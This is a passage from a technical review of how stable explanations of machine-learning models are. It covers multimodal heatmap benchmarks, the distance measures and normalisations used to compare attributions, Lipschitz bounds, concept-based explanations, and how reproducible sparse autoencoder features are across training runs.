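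They were responding to a failure of simpler tests, which mask one modality and leave the other intact. Rankings of explanation methods from masking the image were unrelated to rankings from masking the text (rank correlation −0.06). If a model can answer from the text alone, masking the right part of the image doesn't change its answer, so even a perfect heatmap scores poorly.

The new benchmark covered eight explanation methods and a random ranking, on three vision-language models and three sets of questions. AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the network's attention layers, had the highest average score, 0.102. The random ranking scored 0.073. LLaVA-CAM and TAM, two methods designed for vision-language models, scored only 0.081 each. The differences are statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of a single method's scores across inputs, which is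 0.10 to 0.14.

The score doesn't fully handle redundancy. Suppose either the image or the text is enough for a correct answer, and a perfect explanation ranks the decisive patches and words first. Masking only one set leaves the model's confidence at 1 and masking both reduces it to 0, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. A random ranking reaches the decisive parts later, so it spends less of the test at −1 and gets a better score. Ky and colleagues chose datasets that discourage answers from text alone, which should make such cases less common.

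They also measure confidence as a probability, which can make the image and text appear to interact even when their effects on the log-odds are additive. Suppose the log-odds are −4 with everything masked, and the image and the text each add 3. The probabilities are 0.02 with neither, 0.27 with one and 0.88 with both, which gives an interaction of 0.36. On the log-odds scale that Hasić and colleagues use, the interaction would be 0.

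How much an explanation changes also depends on the kind of explanation. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the image and recomputed which training examples had influenced a model's answer and which internal features had carried that influence. They used a sparse autoencoder with features shared by image and text, and tested Qwen and Gemma models on captions, chest X-rays and visual questions. In the six combinations of model and task, the rankings of internal features with and without the image correlated at 0.54 to 0.80, so explanations by features look fairly stable. Explanations by training examples look extremely unstable, because their correlations ran from −0.80 to −0.56, meaning that the examples that mattered most with the image tended to matter least without it.

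*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) also uses masking, to test explanations of CLIP. It explains 30 image-caption pairs by estimating interactions between pairs of input parts, then checks how well these interactions predict CLIP's score on 1,000 randomly masked versions of each input. This measures how accurate the explanation of a single input is, not how that explanation changes when the caption does.

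### Stable heatmaps that ignore the question

A faithful heatmap should change with the text in the right way, which is easier to check when we know how the model reasons. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026), which Agarwal co-authored, built two such models with the same architecture. The images are grids of coloured shapes, and a typical question asks how many red squares are left of the blue circle. One model learned to use the positions. The other was trained on images in which every red square was in the right place, so it learned to count red squares and ignore the rest of the question. It answered every question correctly on images of that kind, but only 49% when the images also contained red squares in the wrong places.

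Explanations of a model that used positions and one that didn't should differ, but the methods mostly failed to show how. With MultiViz, a gradient-based method, the share of the heatmap on the relevant objects was about 0.44 for both models. With MultiSHAP, which applies Shapley values to pairs of image patches and words, it was 0.62 for the model that used positions and 0.69 for the one that didn't.

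Even for the model that used positions, MultiSHAP highlighted every object with the correct colour and shape, including those on the wrong side. Belsare and colleagues didn't edit the questions, but such a heatmap would presumably change little if "left" became "right". It would then do well on a test of cross-modal stability because it doesn't show how the text guides the model.

One of the paper's criticisms seems too harsh. EMAP, which compares a model with its best additive approximation, attributed about 60% of the counting model's predictive power to interaction. Belsare and colleagues call this a hallucination because the model ignores positions. But the model still has to match the words "red square" to red squares in the image, and the importance of a red square depends on whether the question mentions red squares. That is real interaction by the definition of the mixed derivative,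 although it's simpler than reasoning about positions.

### Small perturbations and the empty matrix

*Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP* (Calixto, 2025) tested nine explanation methods on 5,285 images. It changed each image slightly to make it fit its caption better, so the prediction should stay the same. The largest change to any pixel was 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 or 32/255. For Grad-ECLIP, one of the most stable methods, the rank correlation between the original and new heatmaps was 0.655 at the smallest perturbation and 0.615 at the largest. For CLIP Surgery, it fell from 0.636 to 0.588.

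The smallest perturbation therefore caused most of the change in the ranking. Dividing the change in the explanation, measured as 1 minus the correlation, by the change per pixel gives a ratio for Grad-ECLIP of about 22 at 4/255 and 3 at 32/255. A Lipschitz constant estimated only from the larger perturbation would be far too low.

However, Calixto changed the image and compared heatmaps of the image, so these results belong on the diagonal of the matrix, with the intra-modal constants. To estimate the cross-modal entry for the heatmap and the caption, one would keep the image fixed, change the caption slightly, and divide the change in the heatmap by the distance between the two captions.

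Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for any pair of modalities. Belsare and colleagues compare explanations with known answers. In the other experiments, researchers remove or mask inputs, repeat the explanation, or perturb and explain the same modality. The review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, which covers studies from 2020 to January 2024, had already found that evaluation of multimodal explanations was largely unsystematic and lacked robustness.

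Sampling noise can make it hard to tell whether an edit to the input changed the explanation. *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reports a "stability" score for three multimodal explanation methods, but computes it by explaining the same input repeatedly. For CLIP, the rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.92 for DIME, 0.72 for MM-SHAP and 0.68 for the paper's own method. If that method's explanations before and after a caption edit had a correlation of 0.68, the edit might have had no effect.

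Computation time is another obstacle. Qin and colleagues needed about 7.5 seconds per CLIP explanation with their method and 61 seconds with DIME. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per search for their faster methods. A search of that length would take 25 minutes with Qin and colleagues' method, or 3.4 hours with DIME, for one entry of the matrix at one input. Averaging over repeated runs would take longer still.

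For gradient explanations, dividing a measured interaction by the product of the two edits' sizes gives a lower bound on the cross-modal constant, because the interaction cannot exceed the constant times that product. Hasić and colleagues compute both the interactions and the edits, but they publish the interactions as percentage shares and describe the edits with scores for visual similarity and word overlap, so a reader can't do the division from the published figures.

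## Distances between attributions

A Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures the change in the explanation. Researchers measure changes in attributions in many ways, and the results can contradict each other. Suppose a model gives cough, fever, fatigue and headache the scores (0.40, 0.30, 0.16, 0.14), and a small change to the input turns these into (0.30, 0.40, 0.14, 0.16). Cough and fever have swapped scores, and so have fatigue and headache.

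### One pair under six measures

- Euclidean distance is 0.144 for this pair. It ignores order, so it doesn't register that the most important symptom is now a different one. Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, adds that extreme values can distort it.
- Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the attributions. It is 0.965 here, an angle of about 15 degrees. It ignores scale, so tripling every score would change nothing.
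- Spearman rank correlation replaces scores with ranks and equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared rank differences and n the number of features. All four ranks change by 1, so D is 4 and the correlation is 0.6. It ignores the size of the scores. The swap of fatigue and headache, which differ by only 0.02, counts as much as the swap of cough and fever.
- Top-k overlap is usually the Jaccard index of the two sets of k highest-scoring features. It is 0 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2 and 0.5 for k = 3. It ignores the order within the top k and everything below it.
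- Structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of image quality, slides a small window over both heatmaps and compares the means, variances and covariance inside it. If the four scores fill a single window, it is 0.77. It ignores how important a region is, so a window over blank background counts as much as one over a tumour.
- Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes the share of features that two lists have in common in their top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, and averages these shares with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step. The shares here are 0, 1, ⅔ and 1, which gives 0.46 for p = 0.5 and 0.87 for p = 0.9. It ignores the size of the scores.

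Judged by its top feature, the explanation has changed completely. Judged by its top two, it hasn't changed at all.

Most of these measures also ignore where a feature is. If a chest X-ray heatmap has a single nonzero pixel with a score of 1, moving it to the neighbouring pixel or to the other lung gives the same Euclidean distance of 1.41. Structural similarity accounts for location only within its window.

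Overlap scores also need a baseline. Tan notes that two large random maps share about 25% of the pixels in their top quarters. The Jaccard index for that overlap is 0.14, and it rises quickly as the top sets include a larger share of the pixels.

### What normalising does

Researchers often rescale attributions before comparing them. Dividing each attribution by its length leaves only its direction. The Euclidean distance between two attributions is then √(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine similarity. Van Dongen and Enright (2012) use this known result in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*. In the example, this rescaling increases the distance from 0.144 to 0.27, because both original attributions are only about 0.54 long.

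Rescaling attributions to length 1 magnifies changes in weak ones. The attributions (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are 0.0014 apart, but 1.41 apart after rescaling, even if the model barely responds to either feature. Rescaling can also remove a Lipschitz bound. The gradient of f(x) = x²/2 is x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. After rescaling, the gradient jumps from −1 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. If every attribution in the neighbourhood has a length of at least m, rescaling multiplies the constant by at most 1/m.

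Min-max scaling rescales each heatmap so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A single extreme pixel can then compress all the other scores into a narrow range. If a map has negative scores, the score that means "no influence" can also be scaled to a different value in each map.

Taking absolute values hides changes of sign. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, rank features by absolute score. If fever goes from strong evidence for pneumonia to equally strong evidence against it, fever keeps the same rank.

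### Which measures are true distances

The distance in a Lipschitz bound must satisfy the triangle inequality, i.e. the direct distance between two points may not exceed the total distance through a third. Many papers turn a similarity into a "distance" by subtracting it from 1, and for cosine, Pearson and Spearman this breaks the inequality. *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (Solo, 2019) constructs a family of counterexamples, including one where the direct distance is 0.75 and the total distance through a third point is 0.59.

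A bound for small steps should also limit the total change over many steps, but this can fail when the distance is one minus the cosine. Suppose an attribution turns by 1 degree for every 0.01 of input change. One minus the cosine is then 0.00015 for a single step, a ratio of 0.015 to the input change. With that ratio as the Lipschitz constant, 90 steps could change the explanation by at most 0.014. But after 90 steps the attribution has turned by 90 degrees, and one minus the cosine is 1.

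Van Dongen and Enright give two remedies that work for all three similarities: using the angle itself, or using √((1 − c)/2), where c is the similarity. With the square root, each step in the example has a ratio of 0.87, so 90 steps allow a change of up to 0.79, and the actual change is 0.71. Both remedies treat attributions as identical if they differ only in what the similarity ignores, such as scale.

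One minus the Jaccard index satisfies the triangle inequality. So does one minus RBO for lists of equal length, because it is a weighted sum of distances between sets. One minus SSIM does not, because it is proportional to a squared distance when the windows have the same mean and variance.

A measure that depends only on the order of the features can jump wherever two scores tie, and has no finite Lipschitz constant near such a point. For example, the attribution (0.5 + x, 0.5 − x) has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1.41, but the two features swap ranks when x crosses 0. However small the step, the rank correlation then drops from 1 to −1 and the top-1 overlap from 1 to 0.

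A Euclidean bound can still guarantee that the top k features stay the same. If the scores ranked k and k + 1 differ by g, the top-k set cannot change until the attribution has moved by at least g/√2. In the symptom example, the gap after the second score is 0.14, so with a Lipschitz constant of 2, the top two symptoms stay the same for any input change below about 0.05. It makes sense to choose k where the gap is wide. For methods that use random sampling, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* uses the distribution of the scores to find how far down the ranking is reliable.

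### Three scores for the same heatmaps

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) report three measures side by side in their benchmark, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS). They tested integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME on four image networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer ViT-B/16) and about 70,000 images from ImageNet, MS-COCO and CIFAR-10. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it as a JPEG, using one fixed strength for each change.

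A filter keeps a pair of images only if the model's top class is the same for both. An attribution explains a particular prediction, so if the prediction changes from "dog" to "cat", the two heatmaps explain different things. The filter doesn't check the model's confidence, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar leave open how a stricter filter would affect the scores.

The ImageNet averages are as follows. The third column converts the published rank score back to an ordinary Spearman correlation.

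| Method | Structural similarity | Rank score as published | Spearman correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 |

The conversion is necessary because FASS rescales the correlation ρ to (ρ + 1)/2, so two unrelated heatmaps score 0.5. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar write that integrated gradients and GradientSHAP preserve the order of importance, but correlations of 0.21 and 0.14 don't support that. Sinha and colleagues instead set negative correlations to 0. For two inputs with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, the plain average is 0, compared with 0.25 after this clipping and 0.5 on the FASS scale.

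Grad-CAM comes first on all three measures, and its composite score (their mean) is the highest for all 12 combinations of network and dataset. Its rank score is almost perfect, but its top-100 overlap is only 0.314, which corresponds to about 48 shared values out of 100. For the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM computes a 7 by 7 grid and enlarges it until each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The top 100 of a map's 150,528 values therefore come from a small spot at the peak. A slight shift of the peak, which a radiologist would probably not notice, can replace most of them while the broad ranking stays the same.

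LIME's overlap score is even less informative, because LIME divides each image into about 100 regions and gives every pixel in a region the same score. Roughly 1,500 values therefore tie for first place, and the top 100 are an arbitrary selection from them.

Some of Grad-CAM's lead probably comes from its coarse grid. Integrated gradients scores every pixel separately, and noise in individual pixels lowers both rank correlation and structural similarity. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that, if the ranks of two maps do not covary negatively, their expected Spearman correlation is lowest when the maps are unrelated, as with random noise. A method can therefore highlight the same broad area every time and still score badly because of pixel noise. Averaging all maps over blocks of the same size before comparing them would show how much of the gap is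 due to resolution.

The other FASS results are less reliable. Rotation and shifting had a lower average composite score than brightness and noise (0.497 against 0.557), but FASS doesn't realign the heatmaps, so a map that correctly follows the object scores lower. The published shares of pairs that passed the filter also contradict each other. The ImageNet average is 63.3%, but the highest shares for the five perturbations average only 40.8%, so it is unclear how many pairs each figure is based on. For MS-COCO, the networks had a new 80-class output layer that was apparently never trained, which would make their predictions close to arbitrary.

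### How the measure changes the verdict on LIME

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, built an algorithm that attacks LIME explanations of text. It replaces one word at a time with a similar word, choosing the replacement that makes the new explanation least similar to the original while keeping the predicted class the same. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, ran this attack with nine similarity measures and counted an attack as successful if the similarity fell below a threshold. They ran 50 attacks for each combination of measure and threshold. The texts were tweets and patients' descriptions of symptoms, and the classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model.

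For the symptom descriptions, success rates at a 50% threshold ranged from 2% to 100%. The last column comes from the 2025 follow-up, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, which counts a synonym as a partial match.

| Measure | Successful attacks | With synonyms as partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| "Kendall's tau" | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
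| Spearman's footrule (sum of rank changes) | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 8% | 0% |
| Jaccard index weighted by LIME's scores | 2% | not tested |

LIME seems very unstable under the Jaccard index but almost immune to attack under the weighted version. Much of the apparent instability under the plain index came from the word substitutions themselves. When an attack replaces "vomit" with "puked", the old word necessarily drops out of the explanation, and the plain index counts this as a change even if the new word plays the same role. The synonym figures cover attacks that had already succeeded under the original measures, so attacks designed for the adjusted measures might do better.

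Burger and colleagues conclude that some measures are too sensitive and others too coarse, and they favour RBO as a compromise. The success rates alone can't establish this, because a similarity of 50% means something different for each measure. If the two most important words swap places and nothing else changes, RBO with p = 0.5 falls to 50% and the Jaccard index stays at 100%. The Jaccard index falls to 50% only when a third of the words in each list are different.

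LIME's sampling noise could provide a common baseline. In the 2023 paper, Burger and colleagues reran LIME on unchanged texts, varying only the number of samples it draws. On average, the new explanations were 82% similar to the default one for tweets, 84% for symptom descriptions and 71.5% for film reviews. The threshold for a successful attack could then be set, for each measure, clearly below the similarity between reruns.

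The verdict on Kendall's tau is based on a mistaken formula. Kendall's tau is the number of feature pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. For the four symptoms, two of the six pairs reverse, so tau is 0.33. The formula in both papers instead counts the positions where the lists have different words, which gives a similarity of 0 for the same two lists. A single new word at the top of a list can push every other word down one place and reduce the similarity to 0, which helps explain why almost every attack succeeded.

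### When classifiers swap ranks

The attribution method can also change which model looks stable. In their ICML position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's heatmaps for the same X-ray at two stages of training, so only the model changed. They included only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

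Their main measure is the Jaccard index of the regions with a score above 0.2. They used two variants of Grad-CAM: LayerCAM, which weights each location separately, and Grad-CAM++, which uses higher-order gradients. The table also includes the Pearson correlation between the heatmaps as a secondary measure.

| Network | LayerCAM, overlap | Grad-CAM++, overlap | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
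|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is last under both methods, so this is not the "complete architectural reversal" described in one caption. The size of each lead depends on how the images are weighted. Tuberculosis cases make up 4.2% of the test set but have 53% of the weight in the overlap averages. In the paper's significance tests, which apparently weight all images equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, a difference the paper classes as negligible. DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ grows from 0.047 to 0.127.

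The choice of measure matters more here than the choice of attribution method. Under both methods, correlation ranks the three networks in the opposite order from overlap, so ResNet50V2 moves from last to first. Elangovan and Ting don't discuss this reversal. Large regions may partly explain it. Two unrelated regions that each cover 87% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.77, so a high overlap can occur with a correlation of 0.22.

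Elangovan and Ting argue that papers on stability should test at least two attribution methods with different mathematical foundations, and that regulatory submissions should name the method used. Their central claim also applies to Lipschitz constants, since E(f, x) depends on both the method and the model. The table suggests that papers and submissions should name the similarity measure as well.

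### Choosing a measure for a use

The right measure of distance depends on what people do with the explanation. A radiologist looks at the coloured part of a heatmap, so it makes sense to compare the regions above the software's colour threshold and report the overlap that chance alone would produce. The distance between the two maps' centres of mass, which Elangovan and Ting also report, would reveal a jump from the lower lung to the collarbone, but it can miss a change of shape. For example, one spot in the middle of the chest can have the same centre of mass as a pair of spots, one on each side. If the software stretches every map to the same range of colours, the comparison should use the stretched maps.

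For a loan applicant who receives three reasons for a refusal, top-3 overlap is the natural choice, or rank-biased overlap (RBO) if the order of the reasons matters. For text, synonyms should count as matches. For full rankings of features in a table, Mikriukov and colleagues use Kendall's tau (with the correct formula) to judge individual explanations, because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and Spearman correlation to judge overall trends. They use structural similarity for images.

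Some users need the scores themselves. If SHAP shows that smoking adds 12 percentage points to a patient's risk, a change to 4 points matters even if smoking is still the top factor. Rankings and cosine similarity can miss such a change, so the Euclidean distance between the scores, without rescaling them, is a better choice. It is also the easiest to use in a proof, and a bound on it guarantees that the top features stay the same if the gap between their scores and the next highest score is large enough.

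## Distances between concept explanations

Distances between attributions work poorly for concept explanations in two cases. One is when a small change to the input replaces a concept in the explanation with a near-synonym, such as "puppy" with "labrador". The other is when the explanations come from two separately trained tools whose lists of concepts don't correspond at all.

### How methods produce concept scores

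SpLiCE, which Agarwal used for the dog-and-bicycle example, has a fixed vocabulary. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions. CLIP's text encoder turns each of them into a vector. For an image with the CLIP vector z, SpLiCE finds the non-negative scores w that minimise

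‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ × (sum of the scores),

where the columns of C are the concept vectors. The first term is small if the scored concepts add up to something close to the image's vector. The second keeps most scores at zero, so an image usually has only 5 to 20 active concepts.

Other methods learn a direction or a unit for each named concept from labelled examples. For instance, a concept bottleneck model predicts concepts such as "red wings" from a photograph of a bird, then computes the species from the concept scores alone.

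A sparse autoencoder learns its own concepts. Its encoder computes a score for each feature, and its decoder rebuilds the model's internal state by adding up one direction per feature, weighted by these scores. People or other AI models name the features afterwards by looking at inputs that activate them. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by training some units on labels for named concepts and the rest without labels.

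Most concept scores are zero, so a measure that counts shared zeros as agreement can make unrelated explanations look nearly identical. Crabbé and van der Schaar, for example, mark each concept as present or absent and compare two explanations by the share of concepts on which they agree. With a vocabulary of 15,000 concepts, two images with 10 concepts each and none in common would still agree on 99.9% of the vocabulary. The Jaccard index avoids this because it ignores concepts that are absent from both explanations.

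### Concepts that trade places

Suppose an explanation gives "puppy" a score of 0.3 and "bicycle" a score of 0.2. One change to the image replaces "puppy" with "labrador" at the same score, while a different change replaces "puppy" with "memes". Euclidean distance and the Jaccard index each have the same value for both changes.

The earth mover's distance can account for how similar concepts are. It treats the scores as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the weight moved times the distance it travels. For concepts, this can be the distance between their embeddings. Word mover's distance applies the same idea to documents. *Low-Complexity Data-Parallel Earth Mover's Distance Approximations* (2018) notes that word mover's distance recognises sentences on the same topic even if they have no words in common, which the cosine similarity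 of word counts misses.

If the embeddings of "puppy" and "labrador" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and those of "puppy" and "memes" have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the distance from "puppy" is 0.45 to "labrador" and 1.34 to "memes". "Puppy" has 60% of the total score, so 60% of the score has to move.

| Measure | "Puppy" becomes "labrador" | "Puppy" becomes "memes" |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.42 | 0.42 |
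| Jaccard index | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.27 | 0.80 |

*Interpretable Model Summaries Using the Wasserstein Distance* (2020) points out that the Wasserstein distance, another name for the earth mover's distance, is a true distance, so it can be used in a Lipschitz bound.

SpLiCE is prone to such trades because Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the vocabulary only if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.9. Suppose "puppy" and "labrador" are the only relevant concepts, with a similarity of 0.9, and λ is 0.25. If the image's vector has a similarity of 0.513 with "puppy" and 0.487 with "labrador", SpLiCE gives "puppy" a score of 0.26 and "labrador" a score of 0. If the two similarities swap, so do the scores. The image's vector needs to move by only 0.12 to cause this swap, but the scores move by 0.37 in Euclidean distance, which is 3.2 times as far.

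In general, the ratio for two active concepts with similarity ρ is 1/√(1 − ρ), which grows without limit as the concepts become more alike. A high Euclidean Lipschitz constant for SpLiCE may therefore mean only that the vocabulary contains synonyms. The earth mover's distance avoids this problem. If it isn't divided by the total score, which the swap leaves unchanged, the distance for the swap is 0.26 × 0.45 = 0.12. The image's vector moved by the same amount, so the ratio is 1, as it is for any ρ.

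A weakness of the earth mover's distance is that it depends on the embeddings. "Benign" and "malignant" may have close embeddings, as "increased" and "decreased" do, and swapping them would then add little to the distance, even though this is the swap that matters most to a patient. In medicine it would be safer for experts to set the distances between concepts.

Dividing by the total also hides changes in overall strength. If every score halves, the earth mover's distance between the normalised scores is 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compare non-negative internal profiles across paraphrases and different photographs with a weighted overlap that is sensitive to overall strength. It adds up the smaller of the two scores for each entry, doubles the result and divides by the total of all scores in both profiles.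 If every score halves, the overlap is 0.67. One minus this overlap isn't a true distance, because it can violate the triangle inequality. An explanation that scores only "puppy", at 1, and one that scores only "labrador", at 1, are 1 apart, but each is 0.33 away from an explanation that scores both at 1. Dividing the sum of the smaller scores by the sum of the larger ones gives an overlap for which one minus the overlap is a true distance. Neither version takes account of which concepts are related.

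Bhalla and colleagues used the Hausdorff distance to compare SpLiCE's concepts with the words in human captions. This is the largest distance from any item in either set to its nearest counterpart in the other. It doesn't take the concepts' scores into account, so "memes" counts the same whether its score is low or high.

### The dog and the bicycle

When Agarwal perturbed the photograph of the dog and the bicycle, SpLiCE ranked "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador", although the caption stayed the same. Swapping "puppy" and "labrador" would be harmless, but "memes" has no obvious connection to the picture, so a distance that takes related concepts into account would count its rise as a real change. This single example shows that such a change can happen, but not how often.

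It's also unclear which of Agarwal's two bounds the example tests. The figure's title uses his term for the intra-modal bound, but its caption describes a test of cross-modal stability. The example belongs with the intra-modal bound, because the perturbation affects the image and SpLiCE computes the concept scores from CLIP's vector for that image.

SpLiCE always satisfies the cross-modal bound here because CLIP's image encoder doesn't take the text as input. The cross-modal constant is therefore trivially 0, as it is for a heatmap computed without the clinician's note.

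SpLiCE explains CLIP's vector rather than the caption, so the unchanged caption doesn't prove that the explanation should have stayed the same. If the perturbation moved the vector towards "memes", SpLiCE reported the move correctly and the instability is CLIP's. Comparing CLIP's vectors before and after the perturbation would show whether this happened.

### Swapping one word in a text

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, set the problem up more formally. They assume that there is a true map f_c from texts to meanings, where a meaning is a list of how strongly each concept is present. A good autoencoder should give similar scores to texts with similar meanings, and different scores to texts with different meanings. Since nobody can observe f_c, they measure changes in the text instead and assume that

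L₁ × d_x(x, x′) ≤ d_c(f_c(x), f_c(x′)) ≤ L₂ × d_x(x, x′)

for all texts x and x′, with positive constants L₁ and L₂. Here d_c is the distance between meanings. The edit distance d_x is the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The right-hand inequality is an ordinary Lipschitz bound. The left-hand one requires the meaning to change at least in proportion to the number of edits.

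One-word edits show how weak this assumption is. Adding "no" to "evidence of pneumonia" is a single edit that reverses the meaning. The upper bound can still hold, but only if L₂ is at least the distance between opposite diagnoses. If no two meanings are further apart than some D, then L₂ = D always works, because different texts are at least one edit apart, but a bound that loose rules nothing out.

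Synonyms are a counterexample to the lower bound. If "belly" and "abdomen" are single tokens with the same meaning, replacing one with the other is one edit that changes the meaning by 0, but no positive L₁ satisfies L₁ × 1 ≤ 0. The inequality covers all edits, but Li and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that small edits typically shift the meaning only slightly, which is plausible for most edits.

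Their measure of robustness is the largest change in the autoencoder's scores within a given edit distance, where the change is the share of the k most active features that drop out of the top k. A search for the largest change may well find an edit like "no", which changes the meaning and so should change the scores a lot. A large change therefore counts against the autoencoder only if the meaning stayed the same.

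Their experiment with synonyms largely avoids this difficulty. They had the language model GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one token replaced by a synonym, and averaged the overlap between the original's most active features and each version's.

| Language model | Features in the autoencoder | Average overlap after a synonym swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
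| Gemma2-2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

Replacing one word with a synonym changes about 30% of the top features, leaving an overlap of about 70%, which is equivalent to a Jaccard index of about 0.54. For comparison, Li and colleagues paired each text with an unrelated one that shared less than 30% of its top features (35% for Gemma2-2B). Changes chosen to disrupt the scores had a much larger effect than synonyms.

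The synonyms never switched any of the individually tracked features on or off. Some of these were the most active features for the text, so the strongest concepts seem to remain active when a synonym is substituted. The others were the least active, and their stability is weak evidence because many may be dead features that no input activates. The turnover is probably concentrated among weaker features near the cut-off, where a tiny change in score can move a feature in or out of the top k. A weighted overlap would test this. In both Gemma models, the larger autoencoder had the lower overlap, perhaps because it contains more near-duplicate features that can replace one another.

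### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models have fixed concept names, which makes their explanations easier to compare. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests stability on small photographs with 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels. The average Jaccard index of the concepts stayed above 0.7 for the paper's own model, even at the highest severity. A standard model that learns its concepts without human labels scored about 0.35 lower throughout.

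High overlap between lists of concepts isn't always a good sign on badly damaged images, because the concept scores can change while the list stays the same. Accuracy starts to fall sharply at around severity 3. A bottleneck model computes its answer from the concept scores alone, so whenever the answer changes, the scores must have changed too.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compares a bottleneck model with a standard classifier and finds that the bottleneck model's predictions are less robust, although its concept scores are fairly stable. Both findings can be true because a small change in the concept scores can flip the prediction when the last layer has a large Lipschitz constant. If that constant is K, a change of size s in the concept scores can change the class scores by up to K × s.

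The paper treats it as a strength that the concept scores changed little after edits that flipped up to 10 concepts. But if an edit really turns red wings into blue ones, the scores for "red wings" and "blue wings" should change a lot. Low sensitivity to such edits may mean the model doesn't detect them.

### Features without a counterpart

Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a different random seed produces a new list of features, even on the same model and data. Feature 512 in the old list has no particular relation to feature 512 in the new one, so someone has to match the features before comparing explanations.

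Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match the features of two autoencoders one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They do this once with the encoder's vectors and once with the decoder's. They count a feature as shared if it gets the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, while two with about 33,000 features for the much smaller model Pythia 160M shared 42%.

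The unmatched features aren't all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner responded to short groups of characters inside longer, often non-English words, and their similarity was only 0.10. Any distance that requires a partner for every feature will produce such pairs. It seems better to leave such a feature unmatched and add a fixed penalty for its score.

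In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply that good agreement is achievable and report 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest scores. The two papers disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because 0.80 is the average similarity of matched features, not the share of features that match. If 60% of the features match perfectly and the other 40% have a similarity of 0.5, the average is also 0.80.

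Song and colleagues also have a theorem showing that two dictionaries are identical apart from order and scale if both rebuild the data perfectly with at most k active features per example, different sets of scores always produce different states, and the data include a suitable set of k × (d choose k)² examples, where d is the number of features. In their simulation, with d = 16 and k = 3, this is about 940,000 examples. They used only 50,000 and still recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, so the condition is stricter than necessary. But with 16,384 features and k = 64, the formula gives more than 10³⁶⁰ examples, and real autoencoders don't rebuild their data perfectly. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about autoencoders for language models.

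Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurements in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, where they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features mattered less, since removing them did little damage to the rebuilt states or to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

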